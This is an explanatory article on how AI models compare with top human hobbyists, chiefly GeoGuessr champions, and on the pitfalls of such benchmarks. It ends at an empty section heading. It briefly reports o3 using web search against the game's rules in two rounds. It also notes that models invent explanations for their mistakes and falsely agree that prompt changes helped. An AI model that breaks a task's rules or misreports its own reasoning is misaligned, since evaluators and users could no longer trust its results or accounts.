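# How general-purpose AI compares with top human hobbyists, and what that shows about its breadth and depth

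## What is being compared when AI is set against top hobbyists?

Comparisons between AI and top hobbyists test general-purpose models against people who have become extraordinarily good at one narrow pursuit, mostly without pay. These pursuits include competitive programming, identifying wild plants and animals, quizbowl (a trivia contest), and GeoGuessr (a browser game in which players work out where a Google Street View image was taken).

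Radu Casapu, a graduate student in city planning, won the GeoGuessr world championship in 2025, on his third appearance. In *Georgia Tech student wins 2025 GeoGuessr World Cup*, a report in the student newspaper Technique, he traces his interest in geography to early childhood. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* describes how he placed one photograph of a country road. A red hipped roof over white walls suggested Spain or Portugal. Trees that looked like eucalyptus narrowed this to northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. The signposts were flat and wide, as they often are in Spain but rarely in Portugal, so he concluded it was Galicia. He starts with roads and electricity poles, which tend to look the same throughout a country, then turns to plants and buildings.

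An AI model such as Gemini or GPT can name a place from the same photograph. Leading models also write working software from a simple request and pass licensing exams in law and medicine, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts. At GeoGuessr, they come close to the champions. In *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), Mao, Wang and colleagues tested 23 models on rounds from the world championship, and the best model averaged 4,352 points, against 4,770 for the better human expert in each round. What such a small gap implies about AI ability depends on which humans and what kind of AI system are being compared, and on how the gap is measured.

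### Hobbyists, general-purpose models and specialist systems

A top hobbyist is a person at the highest measured level of a pursuit that few people do for a living. The definition depends on the pursuit rather than the person's income, so it includes the top players who earn money from it. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), a geolocation test that Casapu helped to write, calls him "a professional GeoGuessr player". The 2025 GeoGuessr championship had a prize pool of $108,470 and a peak of 363,000 viewers, according to Esports News UK's *GeoGuessr World Cup 2025 sets new viewership record*. *Geoguessr-Weltmeisterschaft in Berlin* (Catil, 2026), a report on the tournament where the Hungarian player Szabolcs "Debre" won the 2026 title, calls the game an esport. Investigative journalists also locate photographs as part of their job.

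Contest programming is a borderline case for another reason. Few contestants live on their winnings, but many work as programmers. These cases do not undermine the comparison, because including paid players in a ranking gives a model harder opponents.

A general-purpose model is an AI model that its developer offers for many kinds of task and did not build for the pursuit in question. Examples include Claude, GPT and Gemini. When such a model takes images as well as text, researchers call it a vision-language model. A specialist system is built for one task, and its success at that task is no reason to expect that it can do others. Examples include Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go.

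### Breadth and depth

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed the most widely used scale for these differences. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Depth is how well a system performs a given task compared with people, and breadth is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level. The paper grades depth by percentiles of skilled adults, from "Competent" at the 50th percentile through "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th to "Superhuman", or better than everyone.

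Measuring breadth therefore requires choosing a depth at which to count. Suppose a model matches the median regular player in ten hobbies and the champion in two of those ten. Its breadth is ten at the median level and two at the champion level. If one person reports only the first number and another reports only the second, they will seem to disagree about the model even though they agree on every fact.

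Researchers disagree about how finely to divide breadth. Morris and colleagues use two classes, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose a graded scale of five levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, presents this scale as a criticism of the two-way split. One level requires success in task domains that call on different cognitive abilities, such as linguistic, logical and creative ones. The graded scale suits hobbies better. By its standard, strength at GeoGuessr, quizbowl and programming contests together is broader than strength at three formats of trivia, which draw on much the same memory for facts.

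Variety matters even more because the models are uneven, so an impressive result in one field is a poor guide to how they will do in another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their capabilities "jagged" because, at the start of 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

### Why hobbies make useful yardsticks

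Organisers of competitive hobbies have long had to work out how to identify the best contestant reliably, a problem that also troubles AI researchers. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger's *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* argues that ranking question-answering systems amounts to running a trivia tournament, usually badly. Questions that everyone or no one answers correctly lengthen the contest without helping to separate the contestants. In the paper's simulation, telling two systems apart with 95% confidence took 2,500 questions when every question helped to separate them, and 15,000 when three quarters were too easy, too hard or wrongly marked.

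Tournament question writers also list acceptable answers in advance, and players can protest a ruling. Judges on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* once accepted "endoscope" when the expected answer was "laparoscope". Most automatic scoring of AI systems has no appeal process and would reject "Samuel Clemens" if the stored answer were "Mark Twain".

Some hobbies also leave records of human performance, so researchers may not have to recruit and motivate people as they would for a new test. Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, needed many human answers to the same difficult questions to compare the skills of people and machines. They found them in the logs of a quizbowl website, where people answer questions for fun, and drew on 155 experienced players.

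Answers in many hobbies are easy to check. GeoGuessr awards more points the closer a guess falls to the true location, which a computer can calculate instantly, and a program written for a coding contest either passes the judges' tests or fails them. Hobbyists also build up a great deal of specialist knowledge. GeoGuessr experts know the quirks of the Street View cars and cameras, and can report, in an example from Talreja and colleagues, that short bollards with a vertical reflector and a black cap stand in Austria and the countries of former Yugoslavia. Talreja and colleagues collected 800 such expert explanations, which let them compare a model's stated reasons, as well as its guesses, with an expert's. But much of what hobbyists have written is on the open web, where developers gather training data, so a model may have been trained on it before being tested.

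The last reason to compare AI with hobbyists is that AI labs seem to have little commercial reason to teach a model about bollards. If so, a high score reflects ability the model acquired while being trained for other things. James Hays, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech who has worked on geolocation for almost twenty years, says that vision-language models are good at it "even when they're not trained to be good at it". Some dispute the assumption that developers don't train models for hobbies, and it is clearly wrong for programming, since code is one of the things they train models on most deliberately.

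### The other usual yardsticks

Most human scores in AI research come from people who are not top performers. Crowd workers, hired online for short tasks, are the cheapest. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support their users' control over their own choices, used 468 of them to rate 900 answers. The workers' ratings agreed only weakly with one another. A model's ratings agreed better with the workers' average than an individual worker's ratings did with the average of the others. When the researchers examined cases where the workers and the model differed, they tended to side with the model. They suggested that the workers knew too little about the subject or had spent too little time on it. Beating such a group is some evidence of a model's ability, but weak evidence of how it compares with the most skilled humans.

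Comparing AI with average adults measures something different from comparing it with top hobbyists. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, describe a Google DeepMind plan to place each AI system within the range of scores from a demographically representative sample of adults. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult" as its standard. These are sensible references for ordinary competence, but in a pursuit that most adults have never tried, the average score is close to a beginner's.

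Credentialed professionals are the closest comparison group to top hobbyists, but they are expensive to recruit. For *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in planning AI experiments, researchers recruited 24 people with directly related research experience, paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and used the best human attempt at each task as the reference. A credential also usually covers a wider area than a test does. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge, includes a sample write-up in which microbiologists score 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens and 58.3% on questions about delivery mechanisms. A professional licence certifies that its holder is good enough to practise, but it does not rank the holder against other practitioners the way a tournament ranks its entrants.

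The choice among these groups can reverse the result of a comparison. *GeoAgent* (2026) compared models at a GeoGuessr-like task with six volunteers of beginner to intermediate experience, whose average errors ranged from 1,720 to 3,751 kilometres. The models did better, and the researchers claimed only that they exceed non-experts. Humans still led in the championship rounds of Mao and colleagues. The two results are consistent, but the headline "AI beats humans at GeoGuessr" would fit only the first. Readers often cannot tell which kind of human was tested. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports that, of 101 tests of visual ability it audited, 49 gave a human baseline and only one stated how much time its human participants had.

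### Ratings and percentiles

Many competitive hobbies rank their players by Elo rating, a number that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If players A and B have ratings Ra and Rb, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Take A at 1,700 and B at 1,500. The exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316. Dividing 1 by 1.316 gives 0.76, so A should score about 76 points in 100 games. The 400 is a historical accident of sorts. As the course notes in University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) explain, American chess officials already treated 200 points as the width of one class of player, and Elo scaled the formula so that a lead of one class would mean roughly a 75% score.

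After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant times their actual score minus their expected score. If the constant is 20, a player with an expected score of about 0.75 gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a loss. Codeforces, a website for programming contests, uses the expected-score formula to estimate the chance that one entrant finishes above another in a contest with many entrants. An entrant rated 400 points higher than another has a chance of about 0.9 of finishing above them.

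The rating formula uses only differences between ratings within one pool of players, so ratings from different pools can't be compared directly. Sam Patterson's GeoGuessr rating of 1188 put him just below the game's top division (Willison, 2025), but the same rating on Codeforces would make someone a novice. A model's rating is therefore meaningful only if the model has faced members of the pool, or problems on which their results are known.

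A percentile also depends on who is being ranked. Talreja and colleagues describe GeoGuessr's Champion Division as the top 0.01% of players, which is a far more select group than the top 0.01% of people. In a world of 8 billion, if a game has 10 million players, the top 0.01% of players is 1,000 people, while the top 0.01% of all people is 800,000. If everyone who has never played would do worse than those who have, that larger group is the best 8% of players. So "better than 99.99% of people" can describe a decent club player. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by taking their percentiles among adults who have the skill in question. For example, they would judge English writing only against people who are literate and fluent in English. Even a percentile of players depends on who counts as a player. If nine in ten of those 10 million tried the game once and left, the same 1,000 champions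 are the top 0.1% of the people who still play.

### How developers train a general-purpose model

Training has two main stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes in detail. In the first, pre-training, a model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound, largely from the internet, and learns to predict parts of them from the rest. Each error leads to small adjustments in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A large enough collection of web pages is likely to include some GeoGuessr guides and old quizbowl questions without anyone needing to select them.

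In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model by showing it examples of good answers and applying reinforcement learning, in which a reward makes the behaviour that earned it more likely. Some rewards are based on human preferences. Others come from a program that marks answers right or wrong, a method best suited to mathematics and code. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Training on checkable answers complicates the use of hobbies as yardsticks, because the distance between a guess and the true location, or a contest program's success on the judges' tests, can serve as a reward in training as easily as a score afterwards.

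## How is a match between a model and a hobbyist run, and what can make the result misleading?

In April 2025 Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr player in the game's Master I division, played five rounds against o3, a model that OpenAI had just released. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, reports that Patterson keeps several hundred flashcards on details such as road lines, power poles and bollards. o3 won by 23,179 points to 22,054, out of a possible 25,000. Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, which reprints much of Patterson's account, adds that the model named the right country in every round and twice guessed within a few hundred metres of the location.

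### Closing off the shortcuts

A photo file often carries hidden EXIF data, which can include the camera's GPS coordinates. A model that read the location from those coordinates would have shown no skill at geography. Patterson therefore planted false coordinates in images, so that reading the file and reading the scene would lead to different answers, and o3 still found the real locations. According to Willison in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, when Patterson reminded o3 to read the hidden data, it replied that the coordinates pointed to suburban Bangkok, which could not be right for a scene in the Andean coffee region.

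When someone repeats the test, ChatGPT can also draw on information from that user's past conversations. Willison (2025), in *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, found that he had to switch this memory off to stop o3 using it.

The false coordinates could not rule out web search, which o3 used in two of the five rounds. In Austria, it read a web address on the back of a taxi and looked up the firm, which was based in the town of Dornbirn. In Ireland, Patterson judged from its search terms that it had already recognised the road before it searched. GeoGuessr's rules forbid players to use Google or other outside sources, so o3 broke them in both rounds. After readers objected, Patterson reran those rounds with search switched off and got nearly identical guesses, so the result mostly stands.

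According to Willison's summary, o3 guessed better in only two of the five rounds, but Patterson's round-by-round account does not match that count. Patterson compared total points, so a player could narrowly lose most of the rounds and still win the match.

### From distance to points

GeoGuessr does not publish its scoring rule, but players have reconstructed it from their results. Mao and colleagues use their version for the world map:

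S = 5000 · exp(−10d / 14,917)

Here d is the distance in kilometres between the guess and the true location, and 14,917 km is the diagonal of the smallest rectangle of latitude and longitude that contains the map. A map of a single country has a shorter diagonal, so the same error loses more points. For a guess 100 km off on the world map, the exponent is −1,000/14,917, or −0.067. Its exponential is 0.935, which gives 4,676 points.

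| Distance from the true location | Points |
|---|---|
| 1 km | 4,997 |
| 10 km | 4,967 |
| 100 km | 4,676 |
| 380 km | 3,876 |
| 1,000 km | 2,558 |

The score for a guess halves with every 1,034 km of error. A player who was 1,000 km off would gain 2,118 points by being ten times as accurate, but one who was 10 km off would gain only 30. Very good guesses therefore all score just under 5,000, and the total over several rounds depends mostly on who made the worst mistakes. A single guess 380 km off loses 1,124 points, almost all of the 1,125-point margin. Patterson would have lost by about the same margin if he had picked the wrong region of the right country once and matched o3 in every other round.

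In Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, the blogger Scott Alexander objected that Patterson's pictures were too easy. Alexander had no training in the game but could often guess within 10 to 50 miles of the location, which scores 4,737 to 4,946 points. About half of the pictures showed a place name, including one on a sign welcoming visitors to Puerto Parra. He thought "random meaningless variations" would decide the winner of such a test, and the test could hide a large advantage for o3.

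He has a point about the pictures, but the totals show that they were not all easy, and that a few harder ones decided the match. If both sides had guessed within 10 km in every round, their totals after five rounds could have differed by at most 167 points. Patterson lost 2,946 points, so at least one of his guesses must have missed by about 190 km or more. o3 lost 1,821 points, nearly all of them in three rounds, so at least one of its guesses must have missed by that much too.

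Luck matters a lot in a match of only five rounds, which gives the weaker side, whichever that is, a better chance of an upset than a longer match would. In Mao and colleagues' tests, the two leading models' average scores had standard errors of about 200 points after 42 championship rounds. The standard error is roughly how far such an average tends to fall from the average over an endless series of rounds. It shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so with the same spread of scores it would be about 580 points after five. Those two models failed to answer a few rounds, which widens their spread, but even half of 580 would exceed o3's margin over Patterson, which was 225 points a round. Patterson's own conclusion, that o3 plays at about Master I level or better, rests on about 20 rounds of testing, which would halve the five-round error.

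### Which human, and how many?

Patterson is a strong player but a long way from the best. His rating is 1,188, and he has put professionals' ratings at around 1,900 to 2,000. If GeoGuessr ratings follow the Elo formula, he should expect to score less than 2% against a player rated 1,900. His narrow loss to o3 is therefore weak evidence about how o3 would do against a champion.

He also let other people try the same pictures, and Alexander reports that a few of them beat o3's score, perhaps by luck. The more people try, the more likely it is that one of them will do unusually well by chance, so a report that a human beat the model means little without the number of people who took part.

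Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, faced the same difficulty with FrontierMath, its collection of 300 mathematics problems ranging from advanced undergraduate work to questions that challenge winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. In 2025 Epoch gathered about forty exceptional mathematics students and subject specialists at MIT, in eight teams, and gave each team four and a half hours to work on 23 problems. It gave the same problems to OpenAI's o4-mini, then the leading AI system on FrontierMath.

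o4-mini solved 5 of the 23, or 22%. The teams averaged 19% and ranged from 13% to 26%. But if a problem counts as solved when any team solved it, the humans managed about 35%. The model therefore beat the average team, lost to the best team by one problem, and fell far short of all the teams combined. It solved nothing that every team had missed.

Both the average and the combined score can mislead. No team had specialists in all four of the advanced subjects, so the average probably understates what a well-staffed team could do. The combined score gives the humans up to eight attempts at each problem and the model one. It also depends on how many teams took part, since a ninth team could have raised it but not lowered it. As a compromise, Epoch put the human score on this set of problems at 20 to 30%, roughly level with o4-mini's.

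Epoch's choice of problems also helped the humans. It wanted to test reasoning more than breadth of knowledge, so it picked problems that needed less background or suited the participants' training. This reduced the advantage a model gets from knowing something about far more branches of mathematics than any one mathematician does. Epoch then reweighted the results to match the difficulty of the full benchmark, which raised the human average to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the same adjustment predicted 37% for o4-mini, which actually scored 19% on the full benchmark, and Epoch doubted the adjustment.

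Even championship results involve a choice of this kind. Mao and colleagues used the better of two finalists' guesses in every round as their human reference, and they acknowledge that this overstates how well a single expert would do.

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose grading each question by the share of the world's population, p, who would answer it correctly, so that "human level" doesn't depend on whichever people were easiest to recruit. A question's difficulty level is −log_B(p). With a base B of 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2, and one that only one in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. Nobody has tested the whole world, so they use a language model to extrapolate from groups whose results are known. The scale makes most sense for abilities that nearly everyone exercises, such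 as reading and reasoning. For a hobby, it would have the same problem as a percentile of all people, because most people have never tried the hobby.

### Time, tools and money

A matched test gives the model and the human the same items, time, tools and scoring. *HumanVQA*, which put 960 questions about images to people and to 20 models, shows how much the conditions can matter. When people saw the image for 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterwards, they got 67% right, and 13 models beat them. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81% right, and only 6 models beat them.

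A short time limit favours the human at GeoGuessr. Patterson made most of his guesses in under two minutes, while o3 often took more than four, according to his summary in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Hasnain, 2025). Players in the championship rounds that Mao and colleagues used had one minute, so o3 would often have run out of time under that rule. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* pointed out that Rainbolt, a GeoGuessr player with a large online following, makes comparable guesses in a few seconds each while talking about something else.

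The time limit in the FrontierMath competition favoured the model. o4-mini needed about 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. Epoch thought the humans might have done substantially better with more time.

Tools can help either side. The championship players placed their guesses on an interactive map, whereas the models had to state coordinates without one. Web search does not help every model. When Mao and colleagues gave it to 13 models, 6 did no better on the championship rounds. Kimi K2.5 nearly doubled its score, but Gemini 3.5 Flash put its effort into searching and scored zero in all 42 rounds. In Patterson's match, only the model could search the web, which may have given it an advantage, since a human could have used the same taxi firm's website in the Austrian round. Epoch let its human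 teams use the internet and write code, and banned only generative AI and help from outsiders.

Cost receives less attention, but leaving it out favours the side with more to spend, especially when a developer can run a model for hours on one question. The sums are small for single photographs. Goedecke, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, built a test of 200 images and ran it on several models for about $15. By contrast, Epoch paid $2,200 in prizes and $150 to each of the other participants.

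### Prompts, retries and refusals

Alexander's second objection to the match was that Patterson had asked o3 for its guesses in ordinary words. The journalist Kelsey Piper had developed a very long prompt that told the model, among other things, to list five candidate regions and to argue against its first idea. She believed that it improved o3's guesses markedly. If she was right, Patterson had tested the model below its best. But when Goedecke checked this in 2026, o3's median error was 83 km with a plain request and 102 km with Piper's prompt, so Patterson's wording probably didn't make o3's guesses worse.

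Piper refined the prompt by asking o3, after each mistake, how it could have avoided the error. Goedecke warns that models readily invent such explanations and will agree that a change helped when it did not. In general, though, tuning a prompt favours the model, especially if the person tuning it can see the test questions. In a fair comparison, the tester finalises the prompt using other questions before the match.

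The harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and budget of steps, can have a larger effect. Mao and colleagues normally allowed 40 steps per round. When they allowed 80, the average of the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, rose from 4,352 to 4,594, closing more than half of its gap to the human experts. A tight budget or a poorly designed harness favours the humans, while a harness tuned for one game favours the model and may also make it less clear that the result belongs to a general-purpose system.

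Allowing several attempts raises the score of whichever side gets them. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts. Epoch's combined score gave the humans this advantage, and a developer can just as easily give it to a model. Counting the best attempt is reasonable if answers are easy to check, since a user could then pick out the correct one, but in GeoGuessr nobody can pick the best of eight guesses without already knowing the location.

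How refusals are scored can decide who wins. Mao and colleagues gave zero points to any round without a usable answer, whether the model had said it did not know or had run out of steps. GPT-5.2 declined to answer 37 of the 42 championship rounds and averaged 524 points overall, but 4,401 in the 5 it answered. Claude Fable 5 averaged 2,821 over all the rounds and 4,937 over those in which it scored. The human reference was 4,770, so leaving out the rounds without a usable answer would put Claude Fable 5 ahead of the champions.

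Each model left different rounds blank, possibly the harder ones, so the researchers treat the second set of averages only as a diagnostic. Scoring blanks as zero favours humans, who nearly always guess, while leaving them out favours the model. Zero is the natural choice for GeoGuessr because any guess earns something, so refusing to guess is bad play.

### Performance and competence

A model that runs out of steps may lack the skill, or the test may have prevented it from showing the skill. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, approaches such questions using the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. A native speaker who slips and says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

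Firestone, a cognitive scientist, takes his best examples from developmental and comparative psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they expected them to stay in the air. But when psychologists showed babies objects that appeared to float, the babies stared longer than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. The babies knew something about gravity, but poor control of their hands had hidden it. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees really lack the capacity for language.

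Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" when it makes allowance for obstacles that have little to do with the ability being tested. He recommends putting human-like limits on machines, putting machine-like limits on humans, and adapting the task to each when identical conditions would handicap one of them. In GeoGuessr, the model could be given one minute and no search, or the human could be made to state coordinates without a map. If typing coordinates is such an obstacle for the model, the human could click on a map while the model types a place name.

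A model's supporters can always blame a loss on the prompt, and a losing player's supporters can blame the clock. Such excuses should count for little until someone tests them. The chimpanzee study suggests doing this by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Goedecke did this with the prompt, and o3 did no better. Mao and colleagues did it with the number of steps, and most of the models they retested improved.

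The distinction also suits competitive games only up to a point. A chess player who sees the winning move after running out of time has still lost, and quick recognition is part of what makes a GeoGuessr champion. A match meant to show that a model can beat champions at their game should therefore follow the game's rules, including the clock, while one meant to show that it knows as much as they do about how the world's roads look can reasonably relax the clock for both. Patterson's match better supports the claim about knowledge, since o3 was slow and had search in two rounds, but its guesses held up without search.

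Overestimating human ability can also bias the comparison. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics of AI often make this error, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation". Someone who dismisses o3 for confusing two similar suburbs may be forgetting that most people would confuse them too. The remedy is to test real players on the same pictures.

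### What a report should state

Readers can judge these choices only if researchers disclose them. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous knowledge, recommends details that would be just as useful in reports on hobby matches. These include the number of human participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, the conditions they worked under and any important difference from the AI's test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with that standard and found that they gave many of the recommended details inconsistently and a few not at all. Reports on tests of visual ability have similar gaps. In the *HumanVQA* audit, 28 of 101 reports gave a human score without saying how many people were tested.

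*HumanVQA* recommends showing people the question before the image and letting them look at their own pace, because this is closest to how models take such tests. It also recommends letting people zoom in when the answer depends on small details. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance in human and machine learning comparison studies* (Cowley and colleagues, 2022) adds that people, unlike algorithms, get tired, so a long session favours the machine.

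For a claim that AI has beaten top hobbyists, or lost to them, the useful questions are these:

- How good were the humans compared with the best in the pursuit, and how many took part?
- Is the human score one person's, an average, the best of a group or a combination of several people's answers?
- Were there enough rounds that one bad guess could not reverse the result, and were they hard enough to separate good players?
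- Did both sides have the same time and tools, and if not, which side gained?
- How many attempts did each side get, and at what cost?
- Did anyone tune the prompt or harness on the test questions?
- What score did a refusal or an unfinished answer receive?
- Is the claim about winning under the rules of the game, or about having the underlying skill?

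## How close is AI to the best GeoGuessr players?

Sam Patterson, who narrowly lost to o3 in 2025, is a strong player but not one of the best. Two studies from 2026 compare models with the best players. In GeoGuesser Bench, which Mao and colleagues published in November, the best model scored about 9% fewer points than world championship finalists on the same rounds. In GeoRC, which Talreja and colleagues published in January, the best model named the right country slightly less often than three leading players did on average, and it was much worse at explaining its answers.

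### What experts look at

The three players in GeoRC are Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion, and two other Georgia Tech students, Joshua Diao and Tejas Santanam, who both rank in the game's Champion Division. They wrote down how they located each scene, and Talreja and colleagues used a language model to sort their clues by type. Roadside infrastructure, such as electricity poles and bollards, came up most often, followed by vegetation and architecture.

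Small details can distinguish countries that otherwise look alike. Norway and Sweden both paint dashed lines along the edges of their roads, but Norway's dashes are longer. Yellow and black stripes on the ends of a bridge suggest Panama. Dark red-orange soil suggests Western Australia, though other parts of the country have it too. All three experts recognised one South African scene by its wooden electricity poles, which have white insulators that Santanam says look like birds.

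Experts also learn the quirks of Street View. James Hays, who led the GeoRC project with two colleagues, gives an example in *Geolocation*, his Georgia Tech lecture slides. A tropical scene has wooden poles of a kind common in the United States and its territories, and a truck bed is visible at the bottom. Casapu knows that Google photographed several of those territories from a truck, so he guesses the US Virgin Islands. Knowing which vehicle Google used helps players win rounds of GeoGuessr but wouldn't help them place a holiday photograph.

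In another example from the lecture, Casapu combines several clues. A car has a black number plate with white text, which he associates with Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore. The back of a signpost shows that traffic drives on the left. Black chevrons on yellow mark a bend in the road, as in Malaysia and Indonesia. One sign is in English and Arabic, which points to Malaysia, a Muslim-majority country that Britain once ruled. The round concrete electricity poles are more common in Malaysia than in Indonesia. Coconut palms suggest the coast. Casapu concludes that the scene is certainly in Malaysia and probably on the coast of Perak, a western state.

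Most of these clues fit more than one country, but only Malaysia fits all of them. Hays points out that the steps could therefore come in any order, unlike those of a mathematical proof. In practice, experts tend to start with a large region, narrow it down, and stop once they have enough evidence.

### The championship rounds

To test models on the game itself, Mao and colleagues built an offline copy of parts of Street View. A model starts at a location facing north and can turn, tilt the camera, zoom, or step to a neighbouring panorama. The images show no road labels or address box, and the model must give its coordinates after at most 40 steps. The test includes 42 championship rounds from the grand finals of 2023 and 2024. The researchers added 80 locations of their own for the same task, and 160 other questions that test whether a model can name a place or find things in it.

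The table gives the results for 10 of the 23 models. Zeros are rounds without a usable answer.

| | Championship rounds, average points | Zeros (of 42) | Researchers' own locations, average points | Naming places, % right | Finding objects, % right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better finalist in each round | 4,770 | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4,352 | 2 | 4,550 | 60.0 | 26.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4,306 | 4 | 4,501 | 56.3 | 31.3 |
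| Qwen3.7-Plus | 3,964 | 2 | 3,996 | 42.5 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3,923 | 1 | 4,221 | 50.0 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,815 | 7 | 3,468 | 62.5 | 32.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,821 | 18 | 3,164 | 62.5 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2,504 | 20 | 2,667 | 60.0 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,698 | 27 | 2,184 | 46.3 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 594 | 37 | 1,125 | 47.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 146 | 40 | 807 | 12.5 | 6.3 |

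Claude Opus 4.8's average score corresponds to a guess 207 km from the true location, and the finalists' average to one 70 km away. The 418-point difference is at least twice the standard error of the model's average, so it is probably more than bad luck. The two Claude Opus models differ by 46 points, which is well within the error, so the test does not show which is better.

Mao and colleagues call the finalists' score a reference point and not a matched comparison, since the players had a one-minute limit and a map, and the models had neither. The finalists' score of 4,770 also uses the better of their two guesses in each round, which may raise it by a lot. Suppose each finalist scores 4,900 points in half of the rounds and 4,400 in the other half, independently of the opponent. Each averages 4,650, but the better of their two guesses averages 4,775, because both score 4,400 in only a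 quarter of the rounds. The real finalists' individual averages could therefore be well below 4,770.

Claude Opus 4.8 came closer to the best players in a version of the test where models could only turn and zoom from the starting point, averaging 4,646 points on the championship rounds. It never tilted the camera and, in a typical round, looked at only 31% of the scene around it. Many useful clues, such as signs, road markings and the fronts of buildings, are near the horizon.

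Most of the other models the researchers retested also did better without moving. Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 1,698 to 3,939 points, and GLM-5V-Turbo from 3,138 to 4,249. Moving had used up steps they needed for answering.

The 4,646 still calls for some caution because it is the highest of six results for Claude Opus 4.8 on these rounds. The model averaged 4,368 points when it saw only the top half of each view and 4,369 when it saw only the bottom half, both slightly above its score with the whole picture. Hiding half of a scene can hardly make it easier to recognise, so some of the variation must be chance, especially since each blank round lowers the model's score by about 110 points. The average of all six results, 4,480, is probably a fairer estimate of its level than the highest or the lowest.

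### Rounds without an answer

Across all 23 models, 441 of the 966 attempts at championship rounds (45.7%) scored zero. In 200 of those zeros, the model used all 40 steps and gave no answer even when asked for one at the end. In another 184, it stopped earlier, usually by replying that it did not know. The remaining 57 were mostly technical errors or missing replies. On the researchers' own locations, 38.6% of attempts scored zero.

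Much of the ranking depends on whether a model answers at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored in only 5 of the 42 championship rounds, but it averaged 4,986 points in those, equivalent to an error of 4 km. It may have kept exploring until it found something decisive, such as a readable street sign, and rarely found it in time. In the rounds where they scored, six models averaged more than the finalists' 4,770 points, but each left at least 17 rounds blank.

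Claude Opus 4.8 left only two rounds blank, so its average depends less on how blanks are scored. Excluding those two rounds raises its average to 4,570 and closes about half of its gap to the finalists. The other half comes from less accurate guesses.

A different harness can also change the result. In a separate experiment, Gemini 3 Flash planned the exploration, a small model carried out its instructions, and another summarised what had happened so far. This arrangement averaged 4,737 points at locating scenes, whereas Gemini 3 Flash alone had averaged 2,851 on the championship rounds and 2,493 on the other locations in the main test. The experiment may not have covered the same scenes, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a low score in the main test often reflects poor use of steps rather than ignorance of geography.

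### Could the models have remembered the rounds?

Audiences watched the championship finals online, so the models' training data could include recordings or discussions of them. A model could then score well by reproducing memorised answers instead of working out locations from the images. The researchers' own 80 locations provide a check on this because they did not come from a public competition.

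Nineteen of the 23 models scored higher on those 80 locations than on the championship rounds, the opposite of what memorised answers would produce. This alone does not rule out memorisation, since the championship rounds may be harder and a model could remember a few of them and still score lower overall. The models also rank almost identically on the two sets of locations, with a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This is better evidence against memorisation, because developers train their models on different data, so remembered answers would probably help some models more than others and change the order.

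The check covers only the rounds themselves. Models may well have seen other Street View pictures of the same countries, but players also study such pictures for years.

### Locating a scene and exploring it

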